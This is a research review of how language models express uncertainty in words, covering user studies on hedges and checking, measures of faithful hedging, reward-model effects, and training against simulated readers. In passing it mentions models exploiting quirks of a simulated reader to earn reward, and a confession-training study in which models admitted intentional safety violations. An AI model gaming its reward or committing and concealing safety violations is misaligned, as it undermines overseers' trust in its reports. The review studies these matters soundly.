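Hedges led to much more checking in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park. Participants read a chatbot's answers to obscure trivia questions and decided whether to adopt each one. Half of the answers were right. Participants could not search the web, but they could click "View Source" to open the page the chatbot cited, which either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. They opened the source for 30% of the answers without a hedge and 70% of those that included "I'm not sure".

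This is the most direct evidence that a verbal hedge can prompt checking, but it comes from only six people. They made 240 decisions in total, but repeated decisions by the same people don't make up for the small sample.

The evidence that checking then led to better decisions is weaker. With a hedge, adoption fell from 60% to 50% when the source did not match and from 63% to 57% when it did. Sohn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that hedges mainly reduce adoption of badly sourced answers. But each percentage is based on 60 decisions, so the falls amount to six answers and four answers, and a difference of two answers is far too small to support that conclusion.

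When participants did open a source, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one, so they seem to have used what they found. But the published figures are hard to reconcile. If they are simple shares of all decisions, then when participants didn't open the source, they must have adopted about 99% of the answers with an unrelated source and only about 62% of those with a matching one. These shares should be similar, because someone who hasn't opened a source can't know whether it matches.

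An answer can also be right even when its cited source doesn't match. Someone who rejects a right answer because the link leads to an unrelated page has noticed a real fault, but rejecting the answer is still underreliance. The study doesn't report how many right and wrong answers people adopted, so it can't show whether the extra checking exposed errors.

A larger study, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), did report both rates. It asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI gave a verdict of true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window with one click. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

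Only three participants never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that the paper cites, people clicked links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a d' of about 1.0. Every participant had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

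Written explanations reduced checking. Of the participants who saw only the verdict and the percentage, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who also read an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who read why the AI was uncertain. As with the diagram of reasoning steps, less checking did no measurable harm, since d' was about 1.0 in all three groups. The explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, so some readers may have learned enough without opening it. Others noticed errors in the AI's logic when an explanation did not fit the documents.

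The certainty percentage also affected decisions. People used 63% of the verdicts with more than 50% certainty and 47% of those with less. The researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness, so this difference could only shift the criterion. However, calling for more research is a sensible response to doubt, and participants lost nothing by doing it. Someone who has to answer a question today may not have that option.

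Participants in this study also had trouble judging the evidence. The researchers removed the names of the sources to avoid bias, so participants looked for other signs of quality, and some trusted a document more because it contained statistics. If a hedge prompts a chatbot user to check an answer on an unfamiliar website, they could make the same mistake and accept a false claim because it includes precise figures.

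### Finding the doubtful part of a long answer

A reader who sees a hedge at the start of a ten-sentence biography still can't tell whether to doubt the birthplace, the employer or the dates. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how to direct a reader's limited time to the right details. The 18 participants, all regular users of language models, had to correct long answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before passing them on to a teammate. They could make only five checks per answer, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

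Each participant used two interfaces. The simpler one labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, listed doubtful details in order of priority, explained what might be wrong with each, and suggested how to check it. Both interfaces used the same measure to score sentences, which the researchers had trained to predict errors from signals such as word probabilities.

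Participants wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on correct details with the sentence labels, but only 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants correctly judged whether the checked details were accurate 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not significant.

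The study had no condition without any marks, so we can't tell from it whether either of its two ways of showing uncertainty is better than none. U-Lens also changed several things at once, including the ranking, the explanations and the suggested actions. The researchers chose answers with a moderate number of errors, so there were always errors to find.

Despite this benefit, participants said they read unmarked passages less carefully, and one said they would never verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. This would matter more in an answer with few marked errors. If a model is confidently wrong about a date, a well-placed hedge on the next sentence may draw attention away from the error. However, 13 of the 18 participants said U-Lens had made them question details they would normally have taken for granted.

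An alternative is to remove the doubtful details or make them vague. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, showed 148 people biographies in which human annotators had already identified the errors. One version highlighted the doubtful parts, another cut them, and another used vaguer wording, such as "another country in the 1950s" instead of "Paris in 1950". People trusted the versions with cut or vague details more than the highlighted one.

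Some of that extra trust is deserved, because a vague statement can be true where the precise one was false. But a highlighted error at least gives the reader something to look up. Removing false details also requires the system to identify them correctly, and a real model would sometimes remove a true detail and leave a false one. The study measured trust, not whether readers would check what remained.

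### When doubt leads to checking

People checked most often when the evidence was one click away and the task encouraged them to look at it. Even with links and a search panel, participants in the medical experiment did not use either significantly more when they saw a percentage for the whole answer. They already clicked on links for more than half of the answers without prompting, whereas the six trivia players opened sources for less than a third of the unhedged answers, so a hedge had more room to increase checking among them. The percentage also appeared on every answer, while "I'm not sure" appeared on only half of the trivia answers, which made it stand out.

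How much the cue explains also seems to matter. In randomized experiments, the diagram of reasoning steps and the written explanations both reduced checking. A bare "I'm not sure" leaves the reader only the answer and its sources to examine. This would favour short hedges when a good source is available, and fuller explanations when the user would not have opened the source anyway. For hedges, this is still a guess, because neither experiment compared them with the longer cues.

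When people had nothing to consult, expressions of doubt mostly made them follow less advice, both correct and incorrect. The exception is the disclaimer on the logic questions, where participants could at least reread the question. A logic question contains everything needed to solve it, unlike a question about a drug's side effects.

None of these experiments varied both the hedge and the effort of checking. Doing so would show whether the same "I'm not sure, but" helps people with a source at hand tell right answers from wrong ones, and only makes everyone else trust answers less, right or wrong. Distrusting an answer takes no time, whereas a single check in the U-Lens study, even with a convenient interface, averaged between two and a half and three and a half minutes, longer than many people would spend on the whole question.

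## Do models' hedges track their errors?

Hedges can help users focus their checking on likely errors only if the model's internal confidence is lower when the model is wrong and its wording reflects that confidence. Internal confidence predicts errors moderately well, but most models' wording reflects it only loosely.

### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Yona and colleagues (2026) reviewed published AUC values for factual questions and found that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. One study they cite, by Farquhar and colleagues, measured confidence by sampling several answers to the same question and checking how much they differed in meaning. The AUC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Another study found a maximum of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions. GPT-4o mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when it wrote biographies, which contain many obscure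 facts.

Newer models get more questions right, but this does not necessarily raise the AUC. Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing what they have learned from what they haven't.

### The cost of withholding answers

A developer could use a model's confidence to withhold doubtful answers instead of hedging them. To estimate how many right answers this would also withhold, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. Confidence was almost perfectly calibrated and tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily, with an AUC of 0.71. The simulated model then withheld its least confident answers until only 5% of all questions got a wrong answer. The table shows the result for every 1,000 questions.

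| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 750 | 250 | 25% |
| Answers given | 360 | 50 | 12% |
| Answers withheld | 390 | 200 | 34% |

To keep wrong answers to 5% of all questions, including those it left unanswered, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Of the answers it did give, 12% were wrong. With the same simulated scores, lowering that share to 5% would mean withholding about 97% of the right answers, though this figure depends heavily on the exact shape of the simulated distributions.

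With a better confidence signal, a model can withhold fewer right answers. At an AUC of 0.85, it must withhold about 28% of them to reach the original target. This share falls below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or more, and Yona and colleagues knew of no method that reached this level on questions requiring factual knowledge.

Real models face the same trade-off between avoiding errors and giving right answers. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. The models with fewer errors declined far more often, so they also gave fewer right answers.

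Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge their doubtful answers instead of withholding them. In the simulation, users would then see all 750 right answers, 390 of them with a hedge. This keeps the information available to users who can check it, but it doesn't improve the confidence signal. A user who rejects every hedged answer still loses those 390 right answers.

### Errors that no faithful hedge can flag

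In the simulation, 50 errors remained among the answers with the highest confidence. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu and gives that answer 20 times out of 20. Its internal confidence is 100%, so an answer that faithfully reflects it has no hedge to warn the user.

Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge can fix them. They cite several studies that found confident errors in real models, and an attempt by Joglekar and colleagues (2025) to train models to confess. The models learned to admit intentional safety violations, but this did not carry over to factual errors. Yona and colleagues think this is because a model can't report an error that leaves no trace in its internal state. That is plausible, but the failure of one training method doesn't prove that there was no trace.

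### Measuring whether the words follow the confidence

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the measure of faithful uncertainty that most later studies use. For each claim in an answer, it compares the model's confidence with the decisiveness of the wording. The researchers measure confidence by sampling 20 more answers to the same question and taking the share that do not contradict the claim. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. A second language model estimates this probability, and its estimates broadly agreed with survey data on how people read hedging phrases.

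faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

For example, if 14 of the 20 extra answers agree that the capital is Port Vila, the confidence is 70%. "It's probably Port Vila" scores 1 if readers take "probably" to mean 70%. "It's Port Vila", which sounds 100% certain, scores 0.7. If an answer contains several claims, the researchers average the gaps.

A model that is confident about most questions could get a high average faithfulness score by always sounding certain. The conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG) prevents this by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, averaging the faithfulness in each bin, and weighting the bins equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness in each bin equals its confidence there, and confidence averages 50% over the bins.

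In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. When asked to hedge if uncertain, they still scored between 0.51 and 0.63, except for Gemini Ultra, which reached 0.70 on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works. The models hedged some high-confidence answers and stated some low-confidence ones plainly.

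A model can get a higher cMFG score without matching its wording to its confidence. If it gave every answer "a fifty-fifty chance", it would score 0.75, because the average distance between 50% and its confidence is 25 points. These hedges would be useless for finding errors. Researchers often treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 could mean that a model's wording has started to follow its confidence, or only that the model now hedges everything.

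### How training discouraged hedging

The models of 2023 rarely hedged unless asked, partly because of how developers trained them. People compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, paired with replies that were stated plainly, expressed certainty or hedged. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies expressing certainty 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. Training a chatbot on these scores would teach it to leave out phrases about its confidence, especially hedges.

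The human choices used to train the reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Part of this gap may be because the hedged texts were also vaguer or less complete. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people did not favour certainty in itself.

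Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-3 models from different stages of training. The original model and a version trained on example answers used more hedges than strengtheners, while a version that had also gone through preference training used more strengtheners. This is good evidence about models of that period, but OpenAI used a different reward model from OpenAssistant's, so the OpenAssistant scores can't show exactly what happened to GPT.

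The example answers used to train chatbots, as well as preference training, may contribute to overconfident wording. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted phrases expressing confidence or doubt in four collections of these answers. Phrases that strengthened a claim outnumbered hedges in three of them, though many of the phrases were ambiguous. Training can also affect models' internal confidence. Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper cites evidence that this confidence is better calibrated before models are trained as assistants than afterwards.

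A more recent open model, Tülu 3, shows little sign that preference training makes a model worse at hedging on request. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured its 8-billion-parameter version at three stages. With the best simple prompt for each task, the average cMFG was 0.52 after training on example answers, 0.53 after preference training, and 0.55 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. When the prompt didn't ask for hedges, the average stayed at about 0.4.

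Spontaneous hedges were still rare in 2025. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test from March of that year in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedge had been on a wrong answer, about 89% of its wrong answers would have had no hedge.

### Better prompts

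Liu and colleagues found that a prompt can raise a model's cMFG without training. Their "metacognitive" prompts described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. The average score over ten datasets rose by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction about uncertainty, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express it. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

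On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple request and 0.75 with the metacognitive prompts. It scored 0.68 or 0.69 when the prompts gave only the hedging language, without the description of the model's self-awareness. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the hedging language, as one would expect if the model was partly just hedging more often.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found stronger evidence for this interpretation. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence across the sentences containing it. If a model uses "possibly" at 40% confidence and "probably" at 75%, these averages will be far apart. In all four models they tested with a metacognitive prompt, the averages were closer together than with an ordinary prompt. The phrases were therefore less informative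 about the model's confidence, even though metacognitive prompts raise the cMFG.

### Fine-tuning

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a way to train a model to match its wording to its confidence. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how well each answer agreed with the others. Another language model then added a matching phrase to the answer, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% agreement and "very likely" for 80% to 90%. The scale had nine steps and drew on Vogel and colleagues' averages of how people read the phrases. The researchers then trained the original model on its own answers with these hedges added.

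Three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA before this training and 0.71 to 0.79 afterwards. Putting the hedge in a separate sentence at the end of the answer worked less well (0.59 to 0.73). The training reduced the largest model's accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

These hedges probably follow the models' confidence, since the training examples tied each phrase to a particular level of agreement. The scores alone can't prove this, because they are close to the 0.75 that a model would get by always answering "fifty-fifty". An example from the largest model is more reassuring. After the training, it wrote that it was "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*, but "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. Before the training, it had given a different name for *Two of Us*, without a hedge. The new answer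 is still awkward, because "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director" sounds like a denial rather than a tentative suggestion.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, are better than other models at stating their confidence when asked. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six of them with non-reasoning models built from the same base models. Each model chose one of ten labelled ranges for its confidence, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

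The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had an AUC of 0.78, while its ordinary counterpart had 0.68. On another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 had the higher AUC (0.72 vs. 0.64) even though it got fewer answers right (57% vs. 64%), so better confidence reports don't simply come from better answers.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way these models try alternatives and revise their conclusions. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and got significantly worse when the researchers removed these alternatives and revisions from the text. Ordinary models also improved when given examples of such reasoning to imitate. Qwen3 should be the cleanest test because it can run with its reasoning switched on or off, but the paper's main tables list the same figures for its reasoning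 mode as for another model, QwQ, which looks like a copying error.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied the wording of the reasoning itself and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared two small open models with versions of the same models trained on long reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1. After this training, Llama 3.1 wrote more hesitations and corrections on graduate-level questions, and the average decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but its confidence, measured from word probabilities, rose slightly from 0.74 to 0.79. Metacognitive prompts, which had raised the cMFG of ordinary models, made almost no difference to reasoning models.

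The two studies are compatible. A model can fill its reasoning with "wait, maybe" and still give a sensible estimate of its confidence at the end if someone asks for one. So a "maybe" in the reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the model has low confidence, and users who don't ask for an estimate may never see one.

### Hedges in newer models

In their main experiment, Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedge per sentence. The models' average confidence varied little from one hedging phrase to another. The standard deviation of these averages was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean were 80%, that would be about 13 and 6 percentage points. The models' confidence in individual answers generally spanned 0% to 100%, so their choice of phrases conveyed less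 uncertainty than they had.

The meaning of a phrase also changed with the task. Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average confidence on one dataset to predict GPT-5's confidence in new answers. The predictions were off by an average of 11 points for answers from the same dataset and 26 points for answers from a different one. A user who learned from trivia questions how confident GPT-5 is when it uses "probably" could therefore misread the word on another subject.

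Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and plain statements. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86 with plain statements included and 0.39 without them. Whether an answer is hedged is therefore more informative to the user than which hedge it uses.

A single hedge can still convey a lot if the model uses it on the answers most likely to be wrong. The perfectly calibrated model from the earlier example has confidence spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If it hedges every answer below 50% confidence and states the rest plainly, its wording has an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.77 for three phrases and 0.83 for exact percentages. Real models do much worse when nobody asks them to hedge. The rates of unprompted hedging in *Wrong with Confidence* correspond to an AUC of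 0.57.

The social setting can also influence hedging. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same 250 trivia questions in different role-plays. In a neutral setting, most of the models expressed confidence only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When the models played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed confidence, often in both words and numbers. Depending on the model and the setting, the link between confidence phrases and correctness ranged from perfect to reversed. The monarch role-play is unlike most chatbot use, but the questions were the same in every setting, so their difficulty can't explain the changes in wording.

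### Would better truth probes close the gap?

Some researchers expect to detect errors much more reliably by looking inside the model. They train probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. They argue that models represent truth internally but that today's methods are too crude to read it. If so, a probe might detect that "Luganville" is wrong even though the model gives that answer 20 times out of 20, because the model could contain some sign of the error that doesn't affect its answers.

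In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues welcome this research but doubt that it will remove the problem. Probes that work on one kind of question often fail on another, and expecting them to solve the problem means assuming that a model has a common representation of truth for every obscure fact. Faithful hedging only requires the model to match its words to its own confidence, which researchers can already measure without knowing the right answer.

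This reply is a good reason to work on faithful hedging now, but it doesn't show that probes will fail. It also assumes that a model has a single internal confidence level that its words can match. Gani and colleagues measured confidence in several ways on the same reasoning texts, and the results conflicted. The correlation between wording and confidence was 0.63 when they used word probabilities, but 0.10 when they resampled the reasoning steps and checked whether the steps stayed the same. A developer training a model to hedge faithfully has to choose a measure, and the most useful one for users is the one that best predicts errors. If probes become reliable on unfamiliar questions, their scores could be that measure.

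## What would calibrated verbal uncertainty require?

A model can choose words that match its confidence and still mislead a user who takes those words to mean a different probability. Two research groups have therefore trained models on what a reader concludes from an answer, as well as on whether the answer is right. Both methods reduced misplaced trust in tests with small groups of people, but neither test isolated the effect of verbal hedges.

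### Calibration for a particular reader

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define calibration by its effect on the reader. A text is calibrated for a reader if the forecasts the reader makes from it are calibrated. Suppose a doctor reads a model's notes on many patients and gives a leading diagnosis for each, with a chance of being right. The model is calibrated for this doctor if the diagnoses with a 60% chance are right 60% of the time, and so on at every level:

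P(top answer is right | reader gives it a chance of β) = β, for every β

Under this definition, the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another. If answers with "probably" are right 70% of the time, the model is calibrated for a reader who takes "probably" to mean 70% and overconfident for one who takes it to mean 85%. The definition also works for long texts, such as biographies, that make many claims and have no single level of confidence, because a reader's forecast about any one question is still a probability.

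Calibrated forecasts can still lack discrimination, a problem that Band and colleagues' training reward avoids:

reward = ln(chance the reader gives to the true answer)

In a simplified version, the reader forecasts only whether each answer is right. Take the earlier example of 100 answers, 80 of them right. A reader who always says 80% scores −0.50 on average. A reader who gives 50% to the 30 skilfully hedged answers and 93% to the others scores −0.39. Both readers are calibrated, but the second scores higher by distinguishing between the answers. Overconfident wording lowers the expected score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, wording that makes the reader 95% sure leads to an average score of −1.23, compared with −0.67 for wording that makes the reader 60% sure.

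### Training with a simulated reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. They turned each question into a request for a paragraph about its topic.

Llama first wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Claude 2, a stronger model, merged them into one paragraph that stated a confidence for each claim, based on how many of the eight contained it. The researchers then trained Llama on 10,000 of these merged paragraphs to write such a paragraph in one attempt.

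The researchers then trained Llama with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. Llama wrote a paragraph, one small model listed the answers the paragraph gave to the original trivia question, and another small model assigned each answer a probability. These two models stood in for a reader, and their forecast determined the reward. The researchers subtracted a penalty if the probabilities did not add up to 100%. A second penalty kept Llama close to its earlier way of writing, which made it harder to earn rewards by exploiting quirks of the simulated reader.

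The table shows readers' calibration error for three versions of Llama. The comparison version was trained with reinforcement learning to give right answers, but not to state its confidence.

| Training | People, trivia | Simulated reader, trivia | Simulated reader, school science | Simulated reader, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Summaries | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
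| Summaries and simulated reader | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The human test covered 1,008 questions. About 60% of the answers were right in both the first and last versions, so the lower calibration error did not come from better answers. But readers took the comparison version to be 100% sure of almost everything, so its calibration error is just its error rate (40%), and any general drop in confidence would have reduced it. The readers' forecasts covered a wide range, and accuracy rose with them, so the model had not just attached "60%" to every answer. It is harder to judge from these figures how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones.

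The human readers also had an unusual task. They saw the correct answer, because they had to mark whether the paragraph's answer matched it. The researchers told them to read the text literally and ignore what they knew. They therefore reported how sure the text sounded rather than deciding whether to believe it. Of 117 workers who tried a qualifying example, 15 reached the main test, and the researchers later dropped five whose judgments no longer agreed well with Claude's. Most of the confidence statements were percentages, so the results are limited evidence of how people would interpret "probably".

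The training transferred only partly to new subjects. On biomedical questions, 39% of the answers were right and the calibration error was 0.34. If the simulated reader's forecasts were too high throughout, its average confidence was about 73%.

### Training with a simulated listener

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models using a listener's decisions to accept or reject their answers. The main model, Mistral-7B, wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of Mistral played a listener who knows nothing about the world and judges a reply only by how confident it sounds. The researchers deleted the answer from each reply because the listener otherwise tended to accept answers it would have given itself.

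They then ranked the replies. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that the listener rejected ranked highest, followed by right answers that the listener rejected, and finally wrong answers that the listener accepted. The model learned from about 14,000 pairs of replies to produce higher-ranked replies.

In the human test, five people played a trivia game with the model as their teammate. They accepted or rejected its answers to 100 questions without looking anything up. The researchers chose questions so that the original model answered half correctly, and they excluded questions whose answers a participant already knew. The percentages, d' and c below are calculated from the published counts.

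| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong or missing answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| d' | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| c | −0.85 | −0.33 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, which is consistent with better discrimination. The fall in accepted errors is statistically significant, but the rise in d' is less certain, with a standard error of about 0.45 if the judgments were independent.

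Hedges may not account for most of the improvement, however. The trained model often replied "I don't know" or similar, which gave people no answer to accept. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, it gave no answer 25% of the time, compared with 1% before training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues do not report the share in the human test. If it was also 25%, about 20 of the 24 replies that people rightly rejected contained no answer, and people accepted 17 of the 21 actual wrong answers (81%), a rate no lower than before training. If only ten replies lacked an answer, people accepted 55% of the actual wrong answers, which would still be an improvement.

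The original model had correctly answered about a third of the questions that the trained model declined.

Results for other models suggest that the method does more than teach them to decline to answer. After training, the chat version of Llama 3 8B left only 8% of questions unanswered, up from 3%, while the AUC of the simulated listener's judgments rose from 0.59 to 0.72. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that Mistral hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations made participants more trusting without helping them find errors, but detail can become a useful cue if a model adds it mainly to right answers.

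### What misreading costs

Both methods train a model for an average reader, but readers take the same phrase to mean different probabilities. How much of a problem this is depends on whether a reader misreads phrases consistently.

Suppose the confidence a model's wording conveys follows one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. With an AUC of 0.78, the means of the two curves are 1.09 standard deviations apart (d' = 1.09). A reader who reads every phrase as somewhat more confident than intended still ranks the answers in the same order, so the reader's AUC stays at 0.78. But the reader's criterion becomes too lenient, and they accept answers that were meant to sound doubtful.

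Random misreading does scramble the order. If the reading noise has a standard deviation r times that of the signal, the curves become wider while their averages stay the same distance apart:

noisy d' = d' / √(1 + r²)

AUC = Φ(noisy d' / √2)

With r = 0.7, d' falls to 0.89 and the AUC to 0.74. With r = 1, they fall to 0.77 and 0.71. The table assumes that half the answers are wrong, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that every reader uses the criterion that would be best if they interpreted the phrases as intended.

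| How the reader hears the phrases | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC | Good decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 71% | 29% | 0.78 | 71 |
| Always one standard deviation too high | 94% | 68% | 0.78 | 63 |
| Always one standard deviation too low | 32% | 6% | 0.78 | 63 |
| With random noise, r = 0.7 | 67% | 33% | 0.74 | 67 |
| With random noise, r = 1 | 65% | 35% | 0.71 | 65 |

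A stable misreading can therefore do as much harm as a noisy one, but it is easier to fix. The reader can learn from feedback to correct for it, or the developer can show a number beside the phrase. Relabelling the scale cannot restore the order once noise has scrambled it.

Older data suggest that noise within one person is modest. Rapoport and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the same students' grades in two sessions. If the numbers people assign to a model's hedges are equally repeatable, r is a little over 0.4 and the AUC falls only to about 0.76. Differences between people look larger. In Ho and colleagues' study, the numbers analysts assigned to "likely" had a standard deviation of 10 points in one group and 19 in the other. For a calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the signal's standard deviation is about 24 points, so many readers could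 be off by at least half that much.

Researchers can also mistake stable differences between people for noise. If people's shifts have the same standard deviation as the signal, pooling everyone's ratings gives an AUC of 0.71 even when each person's AUC is 0.78. A study should calculate each participant's discrimination before averaging.

### An informative signal and faithful wording

The most basic requirement is a confidence signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, because hedging can't point out errors that the signal misses. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and had them state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The AUC was 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other, well above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in most earlier work.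 But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few different ratings would have changed these figures noticeably. In a separate check of 100 claims from biographies, confidence was only slightly higher for claims the evidence supported than for claims it contradicted.

Developers can also train the stated confidence directly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, which rewards a model for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). As with Band and colleagues' reward, the model does best on average by stating its real chance of being right. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the same principle to the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed list of confidence levels, such as percentages. These methods improve the number a model reports, but they don't account for readers, who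 may still interpret a phrase differently.

A good uncertainty signal helps readers only if the wording changes with it from answer to answer, which is the aim of faithful uncertainty. Liu and colleagues found that methods designed to match stated confidence to factual accuracy can make wording less faithful.

### Few phrases, always used the same way

Noise can enter when the model chooses its words or when the user reads them, and the formula above applies in either case. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask again for confidence in the same answers, the percentages changed by 4 to 8 points on average. If a user accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, changing the prompt would have reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions about whether to accept an answer.

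A short list of phrases allows less of such variation. Models' average confidence varies little from one hedge to another, but Liu and Cohan found that larger models had several distinct clusters within that narrow range. Larger models may therefore be able to support a few levels of confidence, even if not a dozen.

A short list of phrases loses detail. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated model, exact percentages had an AUC of 0.83 and three phrases had 0.77. Under the bell-curve approximation, reading noise of about 0.8 would lower the AUC of a detailed scale to 0.77 as well. Three phrases would be more informative only if the noise exceeded that level and readers never confused the phrases.

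Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, found that models were better calibrated when they chose from a fixed list of phrases than when they described their uncertainty in new words for each answer.

### A scale fitted to the audience

Researchers often assign different numbers to phrases than their readers would. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models choose from ten phrases, where "unlikely" meant 30% to 40%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* used the word for 20% to 30%. People put it at 18% on average. Such lists can help get an estimate from a model, but a user who sees only the word "unlikely" would infer less confidence than the model has.

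Calibrating a model's hedges requires measuring how often its answers are right when it uses each phrase, and how likely readers think those answers are to be right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) calls the first measurement the marker's confidence. If answers with "I'm not sure" are right 50% of the time but readers take the phrase to mean 30%, the developer needs a phrase for those answers that readers take to mean about 50%. Surveys of readers cover too few phrases to provide the second measurement for every hedge. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* notes that a widely used survey of 123 people covers only 18 expressions, and presents a model trained to predict how confident any hedged sentence would sound to people.

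Wang and colleagues replace the single number for each phrase with a distribution over probabilities. They might represent "maybe" by a curve that peaks at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. To calculate calibration error, they divide each answer among the bins according to how much of the curve lies in each. With one such curve and five equal bins, an answer with "maybe" counts 30% towards the middle bin, 25% towards each neighbour, and 10% towards each outer bin. This avoids treating a vague word as an exact figure, but like an average of many people's membership functions, the curve mixes vagueness with disagreement between readers.

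The researchers then look for the phrase substitutions that most reduce the error, such as changing 30% of a writer's uses of "likely" to "maybe". They tested the method on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray reports and more detailed CT reports from a Boston hospital. Radiologists were overconfident when they sounded sure and underconfident when they sounded doubtful. For fluid in the lungs, the method recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". The researchers did not test whether radiologists would follow the advice.

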